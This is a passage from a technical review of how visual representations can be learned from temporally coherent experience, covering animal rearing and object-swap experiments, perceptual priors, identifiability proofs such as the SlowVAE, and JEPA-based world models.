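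One remedy smoothed the finished code over time, and the other trained the autoencoder to be coherent by adding a contrastive loss that matched the same patch position in successive frames. A linear probe measured how well each code identified which of 174 actions a clip showed.

| Features | Correlation between frames | Probe accuracy | Variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.435 | 17.4% | – |
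| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.277 | 19.1% | 45% |
| Standard, smoothed afterwards | 0.280 | 7.1% | – |
| Trained for coherence | 0.299 | 20.2% | 32% |

Smoothing made the features much worse for recognising actions and barely made them more coherent. The small gain in coherence is strange, because a running average with these settings would give even pure noise a correlation of about 0.7 in a long recording. Two other smoothing methods even lowered the features' correlation. There may be a problem with the smoothing baseline, so the comparison between the standard and coherent autoencoders is better evidence.

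Training for coherence slightly improved both coherence and accuracy. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points, well above the variation between training runs, which was at most 0.3. However, the original representation was reconstructed less faithfully. Another version also concentrated the most important information in a fifth of the dictionary. It reached a correlation of 0.462, higher than in the original network, with 20.0% accuracy and 28% of the variance reconstructed.

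The benefit depended on the network and the video. The contrastive loss barely changed accuracy for VideoMAE, which had already trained on video. In a middle layer of DINOv2, it reduced accuracy from 11.3% to 2.4%. On a second collection of clips, with more camera movement, accuracy was 33.3% with the original features, 28.3% with the standard sparse code and 30.5% with the coherent one. When the camera moves, the same patch position shows different things in successive frames, so the loss matches the wrong patches. Dokme and Vishwanath suggest using optical flow to follow each patch instead.

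## Experiments on animals and people

Berkes and Wiskott's slow features behaved much like the complex cells of the visual cortex, but evolution could have produced those cells without any learning. The most direct way to test whether animals learn such features from coherent experience is to change how coherent an animal's visual world is and observe the effect on its visual system.

### Growing up with scrambled video

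Matteucci and Zoccolan (2020), in *Unsupervised experience with temporal continuity of the visual environment*, raised two groups of newborn rats through the critical period, the part of early life when experience changes the visual cortex most easily. The rats lived in the dark except for daily sessions surrounded by screens. One group watched natural films, and the other watched films with the frames in random order. Scrambling the order preserved the similarity between neighbouring pixels within each frame but made each frame almost impossible to predict from the one before.

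The team then recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex. Rats raised on scrambled film had considerably fewer complex cells, and those cells were worse at signalling an edge's orientation when its position varied. Simple cells, which are sensitive to an edge's exact position, developed normally. A later review, *Unsupervised learning of mid-level visual representations* (Matteucci, Piasini and Zoccolan, 2024), adds that orientation tuning was equally sharp in both groups.

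The learning models predict this split, since sparse coding learns from still images and slow feature analysis needs the frames in order.

Scrambled film also flickers harshly, which might have stunted the cortex generally. *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence on the development* raises this issue for cells that respond to one direction of motion. Experience is instructive if its content determines what cells respond to, and permissive if it only allows a built-in programme to finish. General damage should have harmed simple cells too, so their normal development suggests that experience is instructive, although complex cells may just be more fragile.

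Experiments on cats raised under strobe lighting, which removes normal motion, gave a similar result. According to *A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation*, simple cells in cats raised with eight flashes a second kept their spatial structure, except that their receptive fields, the patches of the scene they respond to, became wider. That paper's model also developed units like simple cells when trained on out-of-order frames. In a higher motion area of the cat's brain, however, strobe rearing eliminated the preference for one direction of motion, according to *Development of visual motion integration involves coordination of multiple cortical stages*.

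### Chicks and their first object

Chicks can walk and see almost as soon as they hatch, and they become attached to the first object they encounter. Justin Wood and Samantha Wood raised chicks in chambers where the only object was a virtual one on a screen. To test recognition, they showed the familiar object on one screen and a new one on another, and measured where each chick spent its time.

In *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition* (2016), chicks raised with smoothly moving objects learned to recognise them, while chicks raised with abruptly moving objects were impaired. In *The Development of Invariant Object Recognition Requires Visual Experience*, Wood and Wood (2018) extended the test to new viewpoints, and chicks raised with a smoothly changing object again did better. Matteucci and colleagues reported that faster rotation also made recognition more dependent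 on viewpoint.

Chicks don't need much smooth motion, though. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015) found that chicks could learn to recognise an object from new viewpoints after seeing just three images of it, 15 degrees apart.

Similarity between views may explain this without any role for time. Suppose one view of an object activates inputs 1 to 4, the next activates inputs 2 to 5 and the one after that activates inputs 3 to 6. Suppose also that a unit fires whenever at least three of its connected inputs are active. Once it has learned the first view, it will also fire for the second, because both activate inputs 2, 3 and 4. Ordinary Hebbian learning then connects it to input 5, so the third view can activate it through inputs 3, 4 and 5. *Spatial vs temporal continuity in view invariant visual object recognition learning* (Perry,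 Rolls and Stringer, 2006) showed that a network can learn whole objects this way even when views of different objects alternate. The trace rule fails under those conditions because it links each view to the next, even when the next view shows a different object.

This could account for the chicks that saw three similar images. It explains less well why smooth motion helps, since reordering the same views leaves their similarity unchanged. The evidence from people is also mixed. Matteucci and colleagues describe experiments in which seeing an object's views close together in time improved later recognition even when the order was random, although an orderly sequence helped when there were few views.

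### Wiring before the eyes open

In most species, many cells in the primary visual cortex already prefer particular orientations and directions when the eyes open. Experience then sharpens and maintains these preferences. Counting complex cells at the end of rearing therefore can't show whether scrambled film stopped them from forming or failed to preserve existing ones.

Even the wiring present when an animal's eyes first open may depend on coherent activity. Before an animal can see, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retina. *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* applied slow feature analysis to simulated waves and obtained units that resemble complex cells. It predicts that some animals have complex cells at or soon after birth, most likely species such as horses, whose foals can follow their mother within an hour of being born.

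Some expectations also seem to remain despite contrary experience. *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* summarises a preprint by Wood, Ullman and colleagues about chicks raised in a virtual world where objects didn't persist when out of sight. After thousands of such events and no normal ones, the chicks still behaved as though hidden objects continued to exist. So chicks may learn what an object looks like from coherent experience, while expecting from the start that it will persist.

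### Swapping objects in front of adults

Experiments on adults allow tighter control, because the experimenter can change one association at a time and compare it with the others. They usually target the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Many neurons there respond more strongly to one object than to another, even when the objects change position or size.

Li and DiCarlo (2010), in *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation*, built on an experiment they had published two years earlier. In that experiment, an object appeared above or below the centre of a monkey's gaze, and the monkey looked towards it. At one position, a computer swapped the object for another during the eye movement, when the monkey could see very little. At the other position, the object stayed the same.

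If the brain assumes that views close in time show the same object, it should start to confuse the two objects at the swapped position only, and Li and DiCarlo found this effect. For example, if a neuron preferred a boat to a cup, repeated swaps weakened its response to the boat at that position and strengthened its response to the cup. The preference shrank by about 5 spikes per second for every 400 swaps.

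The 2010 experiments changed an object's size instead of its position. The object grew or shrank while the monkey looked directly at it, and at one of the sizes it also turned into another object. At 27 recording sites in two monkeys, the preference for one object over the other at the swapped size fell by an average of 9.2 spikes per second per 800 swaps, from a starting level of about 20. It didn't change significantly at the other size, which the monkeys had seen equally often, so fatigue can't explain the result. The cells' preferences between two other objects, which the monkeys saw only during tests, didn't change either.

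Real objects don't usually turn into others in an instant, so Li and DiCarlo repeated the experiment with smooth transformations at 15 new sites. The preference fell by 10.3 spikes per second at the swapped size and rose by 2.8 at the unswapped size. At sites that began with only a weak preference at one size or position, swapping reversed the preference and normal experience strengthened it. The same kind of learning can therefore build or break down tolerance, at least in an adult brain that already has plenty of it.

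People make similar mistakes. In 2005, David Cox and colleagues swapped one object for another while people moved their eyes, and the participants became more likely to take the two objects for the same one across the swapped positions. Guy Wallis and Heinrich Bülthoff had earlier shown people a rotating head whose face gradually changed into another person's, and the viewers began to confuse the two faces. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* (2021) linked the monkey and human results using a simulated population of monkey neurons. A Hebbian rule, which made the simulated neurons respond more similarly to successive images, reproduced the neural changes seen in monkeys, and a simple readout of the simulated neurons predicted how human accuracy changed.

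Not every part of the adult visual system learns this way. In *Unsupervised Temporal Contiguity Experience Does Not Break the Invariance of Orientation Selectivity*, Crijns, Kaliukhovich and colleagues (2019) repeatedly showed eight rats a striped pattern whose stripe width and orientation changed together. Neurons in the primary visual cortex responded to the change in orientation, but their preferences didn't shift. Matteucci and colleagues suggest that early visual areas learn during infancy and then stabilise, while higher areas keep adapting. Their proposal fits the results from young rats and adult monkeys, but those experiments differ in species and method as well as age and brain area.

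*Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (2025), a study of mice, describes the evidence for theories of unsupervised learning as "limited to a few indirect observations", including those from monkeys. This seems to understate the evidence from the swapping experiments, in which researchers controlled exactly which images followed which. It more accurately describes what we know about how young animals learn to see.

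### Slowness or prediction?

The swaps made the monkeys' neurons begin to respond more similarly to the boat and the cup. This favours a slowness rule, which makes responses to successive images more alike, over a flexible predictor, which could have kept the two objects separate and learned that a boat in this position always turns into a cup.

The distinction disappears if a learner always predicts that its next response will match its present one. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* (2023) uses such a rule, with a Hebbian term that prevents collapse by keeping the responses varied. The rule reproduces the monkey result and, according to Matteucci and colleagues, the effect of scrambled film on rats. Despite the word "predictive" in its name, it is close to slow feature analysis.

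Li and DiCarlo also ran the swaps in one direction only, for instance always from small to large. Responses to the later image changed more than responses to the earlier one. The trace rule predicts this, because activity left over from the first image strengthens the inputs from the second. A rule that adjusted each response to anticipate the next would mainly change the response to the earlier image. The evidence is modest, since with 31 sites a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if direction had no effect.

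### A preference for slow motion

Illusions provide less direct evidence. They can show that people judge the world as though they expected coherence, but not where the expectation came from. In *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (2002), Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson proposed that the visual system combines the evidence in an image I with a prior that favours slow speeds:

P(v | I) ∝ P(I | v) · P(v)

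P(v) ∝ exp(−|v|² / 2σₚ²)

Here v is the velocity and σₚ is the spread of speeds that the observer expects. The likelihood P(I | v) uses the brightness-constancy equation from optical flow, with noise of size σ in the measurements. For a pattern moving along a line at true speed s, the most probable speed is

v̂ = s · C / (C + σ²/σₚ²)

where C is the sum of the squared brightness slopes. If C is nine times σ²/σₚ², the pattern appears to move at 90% of its true speed. Halving the contrast halves every slope and divides C by four, which reduces the perceived speed to 69%. Low-contrast patterns do often look slower than high-contrast ones moving at the same speed.

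The prior can also change the perceived direction. A thin, slanted rhombus moving horizontally appears to move diagonally if its contrast is low. Its edges are nearly parallel, so they provide good evidence about motion across the rhombus but poor evidence about motion along it. The prior therefore reduces the perceived motion along the rhombus much more than the perceived motion across it. If the rhombus slants at 45 degrees and the perpendiculars to its edges differ by 20 degrees, the formula gives a direction error of about 4 degrees at one contrast and 23 degrees at about a third of that contrast. A fat rhombus has edges with more varied orientations, and people see it move horizontally even at low contrast.

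The prior probably has much heavier tails than a bell curve. Alan Stocker and Simoncelli found this in 2006 when they estimated its shape from people's comparisons of moving patterns. Dong's measurements of film also showed mostly slow speeds with a long tail of fast ones, so the prior resembles the statistics of natural scenes in this respect.

Peter Thompson, Kevin Brooks and Stephen Hammett reported in *Speed can go up as well as down at low contrast* (2006) that fast patterns can look faster when their contrast is reduced. A prior that always favours slower speeds can't produce this effect if lower contrast only makes the evidence less reliable. A competing explanation is that the brain estimates speed by comparing the activity of cells tuned to slow flicker with that of cells tuned to fast flicker, and that contrast affects the two groups differently. The slow-motion prior explains a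 lot with a single assumption, but it doesn't seem to fully explain perceived speed.

The prior can also adapt. In 2011, Grigorios Sotiropoulos, Aaron Seitz and Peggy Seriès found that several days of exposure to fast motion changed the direction in which people saw ambiguous patterns move, as expected if their prior had shifted toward faster speeds.

### Judgements that lean towards the recent past

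In *Serial dependence in visual perception* (2014), Jason Fischer and David Whitney showed people a series of striped patches and asked them to turn a bar to match each one's orientation. The answers leaned towards the orientation of the previous patch. The orientations were random, so this bias made people less accurate. The same bias could help outside the laboratory, where an object's orientation usually changes little over a few seconds.

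A simple calculation shows when it would help. Suppose the estimate gives a weight w to the previous measurement and 1 − w to the current one. Both measurements have noise of variance σ², and the true orientation has changed by d. The average squared error is

(1 − w)² σ² + w² (σ² + d²)

which is smallest when

w = σ² / (2σ² + d²)

With σ at 5 degrees, a change of 7 degrees gives the previous orientation a weight of about 0.25 and pulls the estimate 1.8 degrees towards it. For a change of 40 degrees, the weight is 0.015 and the pull is 0.6 degrees. Observers don't know d, so they would have to estimate it from the measurements. Real serial dependence has a similar shape, with the strongest pull between fairly similar orientations. Guido Marco Cicchini, Kyriaki Mikellidou and David Burr also found in 2018 that the pull was stronger for oblique orientations, which people judge less precisely.

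The earlier patch may not change what people see. Matthias Fritsche, Pim Mostert and Floris de Lange (2017) argued that the pull arises when people decide or remember, after finding that direct comparisons between patches were biased away from the previous orientation. A later model by Fritsche, Eelke Spaak and de Lange combined both effects. Its sensory stage devotes more of its capacity to orientations like the recent ones, which pushes estimates away from them. Its decision stage is based on the assumption that the world is stable, which pulls estimates back.

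### Temporal whitening in the thalamus

Barlow first proposed that the visual system removes redundancy. If it does, its signals should be less correlated over time than the scene. Dan, Atick and Reid tested this in the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the retina to the cortex (*Efficient Coding of Natural Scenes in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*). They played films, including *Casablanca*, to anaesthetised cats and recorded from 51 cells. Between 3 and 15 Hz, the power of the responses varied by only about 10% on average, so their spectrum was nearly flat, or white.

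A filter that responds more strongly to faster flicker can flatten the spectrum. In film, power at low spatial frequencies falls as 1/w², where w is the temporal frequency. A filter whose response is proportional to w multiplies the power by w², which cancels the fall. Dan and colleagues tested this explanation with a stimulus that was already white, meaning that it had equal power at all frequencies. The power of the cells' responses rose with frequency, which shows that the cells don't produce a flat spectrum for every input.

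However, the cats' eyes were still. In a moving animal, eye movements flatten much of the spectrum of fine detail before the signal reaches the thalamus, so the same filter could boost fast changes too much.

Whitening removes only the correlation between a cell's activity and its own past, so the coherence that the cortex needs for learning remains. An edge moving across the view briefly activates one cell after another, and later stages can recover something stable from this sequence because it still shows that a single edge is moving. Piasini, Soltuzu and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal stability of stimulus representation increases along rodent visual cortical hierarchies*, showed films to rats and found that activity became more stable from the primary visual cortex to higher areas. Matteucci and colleagues estimated the difference at only about 50 milliseconds for the films as a whole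 but over a second for scenes with isolated objects.

### Receptive fields from predicting the next frame

Training a network to predict can produce many of the same cell types as training it for sparseness or slowness. In *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway*, Singer, Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on films of animals to predict the next frame, 40 milliseconds ahead, from the previous five. They then trained a second network to predict the activity of the first, and added two more in the same way. A penalty on connection strengths encouraged sparse wiring.

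Units in the first network responded to spots of light, like cells in the retina and thalamus. Most oriented units in the second resembled simple cells, and those in the third and fourth increasingly resembled complex cells. The model matched monkey neurons more closely for simple cells than for complex cells. On a scale where 0 means a response to a single orientation and 1 means no preference, the median for simple cells was 0.47 in the model and 0.45 in monkeys, while for complex cells it was 0.85 in the model and 0.66 in monkeys. When Singer and colleagues weakened the wiring penalty, the first network learned oriented, moving bars instead of retina-like spots.

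Receptive fields are therefore weak evidence for any one principle, especially as each model has adjustable settings. The signals that cells pass to the next stage provide a better test. In the best-known version of predictive coding, connections from lower to higher areas mostly carry prediction errors, while in temporal prediction they carry the features that help predict what comes next. Singer and colleagues propose using this difference to distinguish the two theories.

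## Recovering separate causes from sparse changes

A feature can be slow or predictable and still mix several causes. For example, the sum of an object's horizontal position and its size changes about as smoothly as either one, but a robot controller couldn't find the object from that sum alone. Researchers call a model identifiable if the data determine its latent variables, apart from harmless differences such as their order.

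Unordered images don't determine them. Take pictures of a white dot whose horizontal position x and vertical position y are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Another pair of latent variables is

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

The rotated variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A program that picks u and v at random, converts them to x and y, and draws the dot will produce the same collection of pictures. Any other rotation angle works too, so infinitely many pairs of latent variables fit the pictures equally well. Choosing a distribution other than the bell curve doesn't help if the generator can be nonlinear, because we can stretch each variable until it follows a bell curve, rotate the pair, and undo the stretching.

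The alternatives can also be curved. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses a map that rotates each point around the centre by an angle proportional to its distance from it. This twists straight lines into spirals but leaves the overall distribution of points unchanged.

### How changes fix the axes

The order of frames adds information about which changes are common. Suppose the dot moves one unit to the right, a change of (1, 0). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same change is (0.71, 0.71). The squares add up to 1 in both cases, but the sum of the absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41.

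A Gaussian prior with the same spread for every latent variable depends only on the sum of squared changes, so it gives (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) the same probability. A Laplace prior, proportional to exp(−λ Σ|Δᵢ|), favours the original axes. With λ = 6, it makes (1, 0) about 12 times as probable as (0.71, 0.71).

A diagonal movement would favour the rotated axes instead, so the comparison has to average over many changes. If x and y change independently, each following a two-sided exponential distribution with an average absolute change of 1, the sum of absolute changes averages 2 along the true axes and 2.12 along axes rotated by 45 degrees. The difference is small for one pair of frames, but a few hundred pairs give overwhelming evidence for the true axes.

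Both coordinates change in every frame of this example. The method therefore requires heavy-tailed changes in each factor, but it doesn't require that only a few factors change at once. The measurements of film support heavy-tailed changes well, while the evidence that only a few factors change at once was weaker.

### The theorem

Klindt and colleagues turned this argument into a proof. Their model draws the latent variables z of one frame from independent bell curves, and those of the next frame, z′, from

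p(z′ | z) ∝ exp(−λ Σᵢ |z′ᵢ − zᵢ|^α), with α < 2

A generator g turns each set of latent variables into an image. The theorem assumes that the true and learned generators are both differentiable almost everywhere and one-to-one, meaning that different latent values always give different images. It also assumes that the learned model has the correct λ and α and reproduces the distribution of image pairs exactly. Under these assumptions, the learned latent variables equal the true ones, except possibly for their order and signs.

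The proof considers the map h that converts learned latent variables into true ones. Because both models produce the same image pairs, h must leave the probability of every pair (z, z′) unchanged. Looking at pairs in which nothing moves shows that h preserves each point's distance from the origin. It follows that h also preserves Σ|z′ᵢ − zᵢ|^α for every pair. A theorem by Stanisław Mazur and Stanisław Ulam from 1932 then rules out any bending, which leaves only rotations and reflections. (The measured values of α, near 0.5, require a generalisation of that theorem, because these sums come from a true norm only when α is at least 1.)

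A step of length 1 along one axis has Σ|Δᵢ|^α = 1. Rotating the step 45 degrees toward another axis makes the sum 2^(1 − α/2), which is 1.68 for α = 0.5, 1.41 for α = 1 and 1 for α = 2. More generally, when α is below 2, the only rotations and reflections that preserve the sum for every step are those that swap axes or reverse their direction.

### The SlowVAE

To test the theorem, the team built the SlowVAE, a version of the variational autoencoder. The encoder gives a mean and a spread for each latent variable, which together form a distribution q, and a decoder rebuilds the image from a sample of q. For successive frames x and x′, training maximises

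E[log p(x, x′ | z, z′)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − γ E[KL(q(z′ | x′) ‖ p(z′ | z))]

KL measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they match. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, which prevents collapse. The second keeps the distribution of the first frame's latent variables close to independent bell curves. The third, weighted by γ, penalises changes that are improbable under the sparse prior.

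The team set α to 1 instead of the measured 0.5 because this gives the third term a simple formula. Apart from a constant, the term is λ times the expected absolute change, minus the entropy of q(z′ | x′). With their λ = 6 and a precise encoder, a change of (1, 0) adds 6 to this term and its rotated version adds about 8.5, before multiplying by γ = 10.

The decoder can still fail to use a weak cause. In a small test with two latent variables, the encoder stopped using the weaker one when its effect on the data was less than about 0.4 times that of the other, even though the training objective kept improving. The problem was less severe when the data had many more dimensions than the latent space.

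Scores on the main benchmarks are the average absolute rank correlation between each true factor and the one learned latent variable paired with it, where 100 is perfect. Ada-GVAE assumes that only some of the factors differ between two images. Permutation-contrastive learning is an earlier method based on time order. The last column shows results for a version of the SlowVAE with Gaussian changes, at the best-scoring of six γ settings.

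| Data | Permutation-contrastive | Ada-GVAE | SlowVAE | Gaussian changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes, uniformly random changes | 41.6 | 46.0 | 58.8 | – |
| Simple shapes, Laplace changes | 67.9 | 56.9 | 69.8 | 52.0 |
| Simple shapes, changes measured in YouTube videos | 51.7 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 35.2 |
| Pedestrian outlines, 0.05 seconds apart | 52.6 | 62.6 | 66.1 | 63.1 |
| Pedestrian outlines, 0.15 seconds apart | 58.5 | 67.6 | 79.6 | 78.2 |

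The sparse prior clearly helped with simple shapes, but on the pedestrian outlines the Gaussian version did almost as well, and the gap is much smaller than the variation between training runs. Choosing the best of six settings inflates the Gaussian version's score, but even so, such a small gap is weak evidence that sparseness mattered for the outlines. Perhaps position and size change at different enough rates for a squared penalty to separate them, as it separated the two sine waves in slow feature analysis.

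With the YouTube changes, the SlowVAE did no better than the other two methods. Klindt and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, because rank correlation suits neither shape categories nor angles. For instance, a square looks the same after a quarter turn, but its recorded angle is different.

The data may have caused another problem, because in this benchmark an object's position and size change between the two frames but its shape and orientation never do. Mixing shape with orientation would leave both changes at zero, so the sparse prior can't separate them. The theorem doesn't apply to such data because it assumes that every factor changes. The pedestrian benchmark scores only position and size, which do change, and its results improved when the frames were further apart.

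### Earlier proofs from time order

Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka had already shown that temporal structure could make nonlinear models identifiable. In their method, time-contrastive learning (2016), a network learns to tell which segment of a recording a sample came from. The method requires the statistics of the sources to vary between segments, as when one speaker in a mixture gets louder and another gets quieter.

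Their permutation-contrastive learning (2017) trains a network to tell true successive samples from samples paired at random. It works on stationary sources, but each source's dependence on its own past must be non-Gaussian. For the family of distributions in the SlowVAE's prior, the proof requires α > 1, which excludes the Laplace distribution and the sparser changes measured in video.

Hyvärinen and Morioka's method recovers each source only up to an unknown one-dimensional warp, so it might return the cube of a position instead of the position. *TRACE* (2026) describes this as the usual limit of results based on time order, since the observations don't fix the scale or warping of each latent variable. Klindt and colleagues get a stronger result because they assume every latent variable follows a bell curve, which fixes its scale and rules out the warp.

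They also compared the methods on 20 simulated sources with Laplace noise, using an invertible network in place of the SlowVAE. With one layer of mixing, both methods' estimates had a correlation of nearly 1 with the true sources. With five layers, their method reached 0.975, and the earlier method, permutation-contrastive learning, still did fairly well at 0.902, even though its proof doesn't apply here.

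Other assumptions about time can make the latent variables identifiable. The 2025 review *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* includes proofs for cases where each latent variable influences only a few others at the next step, and for cases where the learner knows which variables an intervention targets.

### When causes move together

Real factors often change together. For example, a cyclist's size and position both change as the cyclist approaches. The typical change is then diagonal, like (0.71, 0.71), so a sparse prior favours a rotated axis along this diagonal. This axis isn't one of the factors scored in the benchmark.

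To see whether such dependence matters in practice, Klindt and colleagues trained the SlowVAE on their shuffled YouTube data, in which the factors change independently. The scores didn't improve significantly. In a version with a limited set of positions and sizes, training on the original data even gave better scores on three of seven measures. These results are somewhat reassuring, but scores on this benchmark were low to begin with, so other problems could have hidden the effect of dependence.

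Later proofs allow some kinds of dependence. *Causal Temporal Representation Learning with Nonstationary Sparse Transition* (2024) covers latent variables that depend on one another's past, under rules that can switch at unknown times. *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (2026) also lists results for variables that affect each other within a single time step and for rules that change continuously. These proofs replace independence with other conditions, usually that each variable has few influences or that the rules vary enough. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) combines varied changes with a generator in which each latent variable affects only part of the observation, so it can weaken both requirements.

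Some work also deals with factors that never change within a clip. *Controllable Video Generation with Provable Disentanglement* (2025) has one theorem for separating the block of static latent variables from the block of changing ones, and another for recovering individual variables. For shape and orientation in the YouTube benchmark, separating the blocks may be the most that temporal information allows.

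### Recovery without a decoder

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the representation of missing or future input instead of its pixels. It has no decoder to tie its latent variables to the image. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that if the prediction error is zero, any invertible linear transformation of the representation also gives zero error, as long as the predictor changes to match.

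A method called LeJEPA narrows this down by requiring the representations to follow a round bell curve, while pulling together those of related inputs. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero analysed it for a world in which each latent variable changes as

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is the correlation between successive values. They proved that the best possible representation is the true latent state, up to a rotation or reflection.

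Their proof splits each learned feature h into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts. If w₁, w₂, w₃, … are the shares of its variance in these parts, the correlation between its successive values is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

With ρ = 0.9, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9 between one moment and the next. If a tenth of its variance is quadratic, the correlation falls to 0.891. Any bending therefore makes the representation change more over time, which rules out the spiral that we could not rule out from single images.

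The proof leaves the rotation undetermined because Gaussian changes have the same distribution in every direction. Sparse changes would determine it. The team also proved that, among worlds with independent latent variables and additive noise, only those with Gaussian latent variables guarantee linear recovery.

In simulations that met these assumptions, linear recovery was almost perfect with up to 2,048 latent variables. For images of a simulated two-jointed robot arm, a linear function of the true joint angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the representation when the angles followed the Gaussian model. When the images came from a trained controller's movements, it explained at most 50%. The representation still largely encoded the angles, since at the best frame gap a linear probe on it explained 80% of the variance in one angle and 78% in the other.

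Joint angles don't fit a bell curve well because they wrap around. In *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to curved spaces. For example, if the latent variable is a direction and all directions are equally likely, a JEPA whose representations are spread evenly over a sphere recovers it up to a rotation or reflection. This requires choosing a representation space of the right shape, because the wrong shape distorts the result.

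### Removing the last rotation

A leftover rotation doesn't harm a linear probe, but it is a problem for a program that needs to change one cause at a time. According to *SplitJEPA* (2026), the rotation can also mix static variables with changing ones. *SplitJEPA* separates the two by using sufficiently varied changes.

In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) resolve the rotation by looking at which parts of the observation each latent variable affects. If one variable affects pixels 1 and 2 and another affects pixels 3 and 4, the variables and pixels have four links between them. After a 45-degree rotation, each variable affects all four pixels, which makes eight links. They look for the rotation with the fewest links, and prove that it recovers the individual variables, up to order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed values and their effects don't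 cancel out.

This condition is weaker than those in earlier proofs based on sparse structure, but ordinary video can still violate it. If an object moves all over the screen, its horizontal and vertical positions can each affect every pixel. Sparse changes over time could then separate the two coordinates, even though their links to the pixels could not.

Actions provide another way to identify the separate variables. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) allows each latent variable to depend on past values of the others and assumes that the learner knows which action came before each change. Its theorem guarantees recovery of d latent variables, up to their order and a one-dimensional warp of each, if there are 2d + 1 actions that affect them in sufficiently different ways. In simulations, the average correlation between the recovered and true variables rose from 0.857 with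 five actions to 0.959 with fifty.

They also found that a representation can contain nearly all the information about a scene and still mix its causes. In one simulated environment, a nonlinear probe explained 98.9% of the variance in the true state from another JEPA's representation, but the average correlation between individual latent variables and true factors was only 0.485.

### Hidden objects

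The complete state can be recovered from a single image only if the generator is one-to-one, meaning that different states always produce different images. Real cameras don't meet this condition. If a ball rolls behind a sofa, every hidden position gives the same picture, so no encoder that receives only that picture can distinguish them. Velocity can't be recovered either, since a sharp photograph of a ball doesn't show which way it is moving.

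Liu and colleagues measured the effect by removing observed values from their simulation one after another, and the average correlation fell from 0.958 to 0.531. The newer JEPA proofs relax the assumptions about how latent variables are distributed and how they influence one another, but they still require that no two states produce the same image. Nicollier and colleagues assume this explicitly, and the optimum in the LeJEPA theorem cannot be reached without it.

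Earlier frames can supply some of what is missing, such as where the ball went behind the sofa and how fast it was rolling. In 2024, Guangyi Chen and colleagues proved that a model can use this kind of context to recover latent variables from some generators that aren't one-to-one. Their approach works only if the hidden information left a trace in the earlier frames, so it can't locate a ball that was already behind the sofa when filming began.

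## Predicting the next representation and straightening its path

If a ball crosses the screen at a steady 10 pixels per frame, a feature that records the ball's position incurs a slowness penalty at every step. A learner could instead let the feature change, as long as the change is easy to predict.

Jayaraman and Grauman (2015), in *Slow and steady feature analysis*, took a first step in this direction. For three evenly spaced frames a, b and c, they trained a network to produce representations z such that

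z(b) − z(a) ≈ z(c) − z(b)

They called such features steady. The ball's positions of 100, 110 and 120 pixels are perfectly steady because both differences are 10. A feature that flickers from 0 to 1 and back changes much less at each step, but its changes, +1 and −1, have opposite signs. A slowness penalty therefore favours the flicker, while a steadiness penalty favours the ball's position.

A constant representation is also perfectly steady, so Jayaraman and Grauman used a contrastive loss. It pulls the two differences between successive frames' representations together when the frames are in sequence, and pushes them apart when the third frame comes from too late in the video. They trained with this loss, a slowness loss and a classification loss on a few labelled images.

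Training a representation to change steadily from frame to frame encourages equivariance. A representation is invariant to a change in the image if it stays the same, and equivariant if it changes in a simple, consistent way. For example, moving a cup a fixed distance to the right might always add the same amount to one of the numbers in the representation. When a camera pans steadily, nearly the same small transformation separates each frame from the next, so an equivariant representation takes nearly the same step each time.

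To test this, Jayaraman and Grauman predicted the third frame's representation from the first two as 2z(b) − z(a), then ranked a large pool of images by their distance from it. For rotating toys, the correct image was on average 0.53% of the way down the list, compared with 0.91% for the better of two slow-feature methods. For clips of human actions, the figures were 1.78% and 2.27%. A common mistake on these clips was choosing the second frame again, probably because so little had moved.

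Recognition accuracy also rose, again compared with the better slow-feature method, from 39.2% to 42.8% on 25 toys, from 19.3% to 21.0% on 10 human actions and from 1.2% to 1.7% on 397 types of scene. The networks were small and had only five or six labelled images per category, so these results show that adding steadiness to slowness improved recognition, but not that the resulting networks were good at it.

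### How a JEPA learns

Continuing in a straight line is a fixed rule for prediction, whereas a JEPA learns its own rule. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use one of the simplest versions, a world model that also receives the agent's action a:

z_t = encoder(frame t)

ẑ_{t+1} = predictor(z_t, a_t)

L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖²

If the predictor simply returned z_t, this would be the slowness loss. If it returned 2z_t − z_{t−1}, it would be a steadiness loss.

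Training adjusts the encoder and predictor together, so the loss can fall because the predictions get better or because the representation gets easier to predict. The encoder may drop the exact flutter of leaves, which no predictor could get right. Leaving out detail seems to help with control. When Maes and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing the pixels, their model's success at pushing a block into place fell from 96% to 86%. But discarding all detail leads to collapse, and even without collapse, the features that are easiest to predict may not be the useful ones.

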